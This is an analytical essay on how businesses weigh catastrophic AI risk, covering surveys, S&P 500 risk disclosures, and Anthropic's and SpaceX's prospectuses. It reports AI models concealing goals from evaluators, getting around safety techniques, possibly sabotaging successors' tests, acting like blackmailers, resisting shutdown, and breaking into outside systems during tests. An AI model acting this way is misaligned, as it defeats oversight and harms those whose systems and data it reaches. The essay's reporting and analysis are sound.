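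The threshold for these figures is a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. The specialists may also have been more worried than other experts, since some volunteered and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers are known to have invited completed the survey. Experts on a risk also often give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good records do.

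The specialists' 17% for misalignment cannot be compared with the executives' 42% for extinction, because the 17% is an average probability of a very large harm and the 42% is the share of executives who thought a much larger harm possible. A specialist who gave extinction even a 1% chance could have answered yes to Yale's question.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the specialists to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Over-reliance on AI came eighth, although it had come twentieth by severity. The two rankings came from partly different groups, because every specialist could choose from the whole list of concerns. Even so, lists of top concerns, which most polls of executives ask for, are a poor guide to how much harm people expect.

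The specialists said AI developers and governments were most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks, and that users and the public were most vulnerable to them. Most of the executives in the other polls run companies that use AI, in industries such as finance, which the specialists rated one of the three most vulnerable. On this view, a bank has good reason to worry about AI but limited control over the source of the risks.

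MIT's business school had a limited role in the study. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with psychologists at the University of Queensland, as affiliated with both the school and MIT's computer science laboratory. Neil Thompson, a research scientist at the school, directs the group, supervised the study and raised the money for it from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis. The school's press office publicised the results, which Thompson called "a call to arms". The school's involvement shows that a leading business school was willing to be publicly associated with research on catastrophic risk, but the study contains no separate results for managers.

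### Worry and spending

The groups of executives who reported worries about AI in surveys mostly kept spending. When AI reached the top of the Conference Board's list in early 2026, the share of chief executives planning to raise capital spending also rose, from 22% to 35%. In autumn, their concerns about AI grew and their confidence in the economy fell, but they mostly kept to their plans. In a KPMG poll of 100 chief executives early in the year, reported by TechSpot, one in four believed there was an AI bubble, yet almost 80% were committing at least 5% of their capital budgets to AI.

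These published figures are group totals, so they do not show that any one executive was hypocritical in worrying about AI while planning to spend more. In the Conference Board's February survey, 60% named AI as a top concern and 35% planned to spend more, but all of the 35% could have come from the 40% who did not name AI.

An executive who both worries about AI and spends on it could have any of several reasons, and the polls described above would not distinguish between them. One who fears falling behind will buy more AI because of that worry. One who fears extinction may think a company that only uses AI can do nothing about it. Another may want every company to slow down but refuse to go first, as the laboratories do. Others may have told a pollster, without much thought, that AI could end the world, because the answer had no consequences for them.

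A gap between worry and action is also common with risks unrelated to extinction. Powerful quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects companies' data. In KPMG's survey of 400 chief executives, 62% knew of this risk but did not treat it as a priority, and only 4% had plans for it. Yet 34% said that quantum attacks were driving some of their security spending, so at least 30% were spending money without a plan. The share of companies acting on the risk therefore depends on whether one counts plans or spending. Another 20% were spending more because American executive orders require new encryption by 2030 or 2031. No company faces that kind of pressure over the extinction statement.

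Companies also often fail to use what they know. According to The Conference Board's *As Threats Intensify, Just 27% of Companies Proactively Use Risk Intelligence* (2026), nearly 70% of surveyed executives and practitioners had specialists who provided information about risks of all kinds, but only 27% of companies used it proactively in decisions. A board that ignored a warning about loss of control over AI might therefore be treating it like any other warning.

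To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask executives how likely they think a loss of control is and what they believe their own company could do about it, then compare each person's answers with the company's decisions. None of these polls did so. As a partial check, Thompson's team plans to read the public documents of AI developers and large companies to see whether their responses are in proportion to the specialists' concerns. These documents, which include statements to investors, do not record what a chief executive privately expects.

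## What companies told investors about AI risk

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors in their filings what could go wrong. Unlike a chief executive's answer to a pollster, a misleading filing can lead investors to sue, so companies are careful about which risks they include and how they word them.

### How lawyers write a risk factor

A risk factor is a passage in a company's securities filing that warns investors of something that could harm the business. Risk factors appear mainly in Form S-1, which contains the prospectus and which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public, and in Form 10-K, the annual report it files afterward. The company's executives and lawyers draft the risk factors, and lawyers for the banks that sell the shares check the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you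 price the end of the world?* (2026) names Wilson Sonsini as the law firm working on Anthropic's share offering, and Cooley and Wachtell as the firms working on OpenAI's.

SpaceX has to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. When an event may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how serious it would be, so a company may have to disclose a disaster it considers very unlikely. In their Reuters report on SpaceX's filing, Satter, Wang and Dastin point out that a company does not necessarily expect every outcome it lists.

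Leaving out a risk usually costs a company more than including it. Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at $50, and the price falls to $20 after an accident that the prospectus did not warn about. She has lost $3,000 and can argue that the omission misled her. Under the Securities Act of 1933, she does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If the prospectus had described the danger, her case would be much weaker. If the accident never happens, the company has only added a paragraph it did not need. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive".

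The law also limits what companies can write to protect themselves from lawsuits. SEC rules discourage listing risks that could apply to any company. Extinction would affect every company, so a supermarket has little reason to mention it, whatever its directors believe. A company can also face legal trouble for describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned about privacy failures without revealing one it had already found.

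### How many companies disclose AI risks

The Conference Board and the data firm ESGAUGE examined the 10-K filings of S&P 500 companies. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* reports that the share disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by 15 August 2025. Vien (2025) gives the 2024 figure as 58% and notes that the study defined AI broadly.

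The most common type of risk in 2025 was damage to reputation, which 38% of companies disclosed. Their reasons included AI projects that fail to deliver what the company promised (45 companies) and errors in products that consumers use (42). Cybersecurity came second at 20%, the same share as in 2024. The number of companies disclosing an AI risk grew fastest in finance, health care and industry. In health care, it rose from 5 to 47 in two years.

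The press release *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, April 2026) puts the 2025 share at 83%. The August cut-off for the 72% figure probably explains most of the difference, because a company such as Apple, whose financial year ends in September, files its report in the autumn. If the 72% is a share of all 500 companies, about 360 had disclosed a risk by August, and 55 later filers could have brought the total to 415, or 83%.

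This explanation fails if the 72% is a share of only those companies that had filed by August. Even if every late filer disclosed a risk, late filers would have to make up a share *L* of the index such that

0.72(1 − *L*) + *L* = 0.83,

which gives *L* ≈ 39%. The true share is far lower, since most large American companies report on the calendar year and file by March. The Conference Board would then also have had to change what it counted. Both releases give 12% for 2023, which makes a change in the definition less likely and favours the first explanation.

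Other researchers have made similar counts. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* describes one by the Autonomy Institute and another by Maastricht University.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference Board, 2025 | S&P 500 filings up to 15 August 2025 | Companies disclosing a material AI risk | 72% |
| Conference Board, April 2026 | S&P 500, 2025 | Companies disclosing AI as a risk | 83% |
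| Autonomy Institute | 503 S&P 500 filings, 2025 | Companies that added or expanded AI risk factors | 76% |
| Maastricht University | Companies filing 10-Ks, 2024 | Companies mentioning AI in their risk factors | 43% |

Autonomy measured change from the year before. Any company that expanded a warning about AI must have mentioned AI, so at least 76% of these companies mentioned it. This fits the Conference Board's later figure better than its earlier one. Maastricht's figure is well below the Conference Board's 58% for the same year, probably because Maastricht's sample includes many smaller companies. Maastricht's figure was still seven times the share for 2022, which must have been about 6%.

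The number of companies disclosing AI risks also rose in Europe after 2023. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a clear increase among companies in the S&P Europe 350, led by finance, industry, communications and information technology.

None of the categories in these published results covers loss of control. The closest is a group of six companies whose filings discussed uncertain legal questions, including who must pay when an autonomous AI system causes harm and disputes over training data. Autonomy found that a third of S&P 500 companies had expanded their discussion of malicious actors who use AI, and that the number mentioning bias had risen from 70 to 146. In Maastricht's study, legal and competitive risks were the most common. Its technical risks include poor data and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. These problems could hide misalignment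 but usually lead only to errors.

The Conference Board's published categories are incomplete. About 190 companies, or 38% of the index, disclosed a risk to their reputation, but the three listed reasons account for at most 111 of them. At least 79 must have given other reasons, and a few of those could concern autonomous systems. The published counts therefore don't rule out that some large companies mentioned loss of control, but any such warnings were too rare to appear among the main results.

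The rise from 12% to 72% is also weak evidence that the warnings of 2023 influenced these companies. The Conference Board attributes the rise to AI's move from small trials to systems that businesses depend on, which would have given companies more to disclose even if nobody had written the pause letter. Companies may also have copied one another, since a bank's lawyers will find it harder to defend saying nothing about AI once most of its competitors warn about it.

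Directors sign these filings and can be personally liable for what is in a prospectus, but few have disclosed expertise in AI. According to PR Newswire, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. If boards have 11 members on average, fewer than a third of boards can include a director with disclosed AI expertise. These figures depend on what companies write in directors' biographies, so they may miss directors who understand AI well. They may also count directors who have experience selling AI but no knowledge of alignment.

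### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

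The length of Anthropic's list alone is not good evidence of unusual openness. Mills also gives a figure of 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Many of the risks Anthropic lists are also ordinary, such as losing key staff or a major customer.

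The passages on autonomous systems are much less ordinary. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the most important ones at length, and other reports quote more. Together, the quoted passages contain most of the loss-of-control argument.

| | What Anthropic told investors | Compared with the original argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misalignment with human intentions, badly specified objectives and self-preserving behaviour; also misuse and weapons | Kept, alongside other causes |
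| Mechanism | Models get better at concealing their objectives, so people become less able to measure alignment | Kept |
| Scale | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but most consequences are losses to Anthropic | Named, then largely replaced |
| Remedy | AI companies must invest in safety and alignment | Kept, without a pause |

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The mechanism is clearer in this disclosure than in either of the 2023 statements. In the support agent example, the auditors failed because of the same difficulty, as the system recognised which tickets they would check.

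Anthropic also described how misalignment could pass from one model to the next. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its research, including safety research. If one of them has an unintended goal, it could weaken a safety test or introduce a flaw into its successor's training. Developers would then be using a faulty test on a more capable and possibly worse-aligned model.

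The filing also covers the passive form of loss of control. Mills reports that it warns AI systems could do autonomous work too fast for human reviewers to monitor. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing mentions over-reliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. In the filing, Anthropic therefore paid more attention to this danger within the company than among its customers.

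The warning about extinction is more guarded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it is brief and in the passive voice. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and goes on to list outside researchers, regulators and others who share the concerns. Anthropic does not say whether it agrees with them. But it states directly that "there is a risk" of misaligned systems taking harmful actions at scale.

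Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more direct than the filing. Nolan reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The sentence in the filing contains no probability, which leaves it as vague as Yale's question to chief executives.

By the four-question test, the filing as a whole comes closer to taking up the argument than most business texts published since 2023. It names an unintended goal, explains why people might not detect it, mentions extinction and calls for work on alignment. But these parts are scattered across a very long document, and the individual risk factors usually end with a harm smaller than extinction.

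### How harm to humanity becomes harm to the business

One passage concerns models that develop faster than Anthropic can make them safe. In Ortutay's quotation, this could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which "could adversely affect our business". A dangerous system could thus lower profits through the reactions of people outside the company, such as regulators who impose new rules or customers who leave.

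Another warning in the filing is that an accident at one of Anthropic's rivals could turn the public against the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. Such regulation is listed as a harm in the filing, but for people who worry about loss of control, it might be a good outcome because it could prevent something worse.

Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, the online publication The State of AI predicted that the company would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputation and legal liability, because securities law rests on the assumption that the worst outcome for an investor is financial. The prediction was mostly right, although the prospectus also mentioned "existential risks to humanity".

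The financial version of the risk understates harms larger than the company's value, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and has to pay for all the damage it causes. If an accident does $20 billion of damage, the shareholders lose $20 billion. If it does $1 trillion of damage, they lose $100 billion and other people bear the remaining $900 billion. If it kills everyone, the shareholders' financial loss is still $100 billion.

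Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the damage from a catastrophic incident might be more than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. The company might then have to pay for the damage itself, which is a risk to its investors, and the people harmed might find that nobody can compensate them.

A prospectus exists to inform people who may buy shares, so none of this requires bad faith. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to others. His register of 103 AI risks includes a Dutch fraud algorithm's false accusations and the trauma of Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests with the public's, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its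 conduct affects. A Public Risk Statement could describe harm to humanity directly, rather than as a cost to Anthropic. But a register of past harms could not include a catastrophe that has never happened, so the statement would also need forecasts.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX is a useful comparison because it had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, before it filed for its own share offering. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, gives the company's industry code as 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing rather than rockets.

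The AI risks reporters found in SpaceX's filings were mostly present harms and commercial failure. Satter and colleagues describe a warning about allegations that people had used SpaceX's AI products to make explicit images without consent, including images of children. SpaceX added that investigations could lead to lawsuits and the loss of some markets, "which has occurred in the past". PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes a passage about features that make Grok less reserved, including an "Unhinged" voice mode. In April, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that SpaceX had warned investors about its plans for data centres in space, which depend on unproven technology.

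In its passage about explicit images, SpaceX describes AI as a product that customers can misuse. Anthropic's passages on misalignment describe a system that could act against people's intentions. Both companies present the harm as legal and commercial losses, but only Anthropic keeps the original cause, misalignment. Musk signed the pause letter, so whether an executive worries about AI does not fully explain the difference.

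The comparison is limited because reporters choose passages that will interest their readers, and SpaceX's 38 pages of risk factors may include others about autonomous AI. The businesses also differ. Anthropic depends almost entirely on AI, while SpaceX also launches rockets, so SpaceX has less reason to discuss the dangers of AI at length in its prospectus, even if its executives are just as worried about them.

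Several nonprofits thought SpaceX should have been more worried. Before it submitted its prospectus, they signed a letter about the safety of xAI's products, WIRED reported. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-wrote the letter, considered xAI's safety practices worse than those of the other leading laboratories "nearly across the board". If he was right, a short list of AI risks could reflect less attention to safety rather than less danger.

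### Candour or legal protection

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus "unusually candid", which is reasonable because Anthropic included details that could put off buyers. It told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

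Legal caution could also explain these disclosures. ABC News had already reported on Anthropic's models hacking outside organisations during tests, so omitting this would have risked a lawsuit. After the Alphabet case, describing such incidents as merely possible would also have been unwise. Anthropic instead wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is both honest and good legal drafting.

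A company that had never mentioned extinction could probably leave it out of its prospectus. But Anthropic's chief executive had given it a probability of at least 10%, so if the company had left it out, any investor who lost money after a disaster could have quoted him in court. Openness has legal risks too, and Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

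Marketing may also have been a factor. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The company emphasises safety to attract business customers, and a warning about dangerous AI can make a careful supplier look more attractive.

Any of these motives would have led Anthropic to include the warning, so its presence cannot show which was strongest. The warnings can also conflict. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Yet Ortutay quotes a warning that AI's contribution to research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The plan could therefore lose investors money by failing or endanger everyone by working too well. A lawyer can list both risks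 without ranking them, but a company that wants to manage the danger has to decide which matters more.

Earlier drafts of Anthropic's prospectus would be better evidence of why it warned investors about misalignment. Companies often submit a prospectus to the SEC confidentially before they publish it, and the drafts and the SEC's letters about them later become public. If the first draft included the passages on misalignment, Anthropic was more likely being candid, but if it added them only after the SEC asked about Amodei's public statements, it was more likely seeking legal protection. If OpenAI's lawyers repeat Anthropic's sentences almost word for word in its prospectus, the warning will have become standard legal language, and its appearance in later filings will be very weak evidence of what any company believes.

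Actions Anthropic takes at its own expense would be even more informative, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too. Slowing down would be expensive. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of how much computing power it uses.

Outside shareholders, however, would find it hard to stop Anthropic from slowing down. The founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board, according to a report in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). If Anthropic's tests showed that a new model was hiding its goals, the founders could delay its release and accept the loss, or release it and rely on the warning in the prospectus if investors sued.
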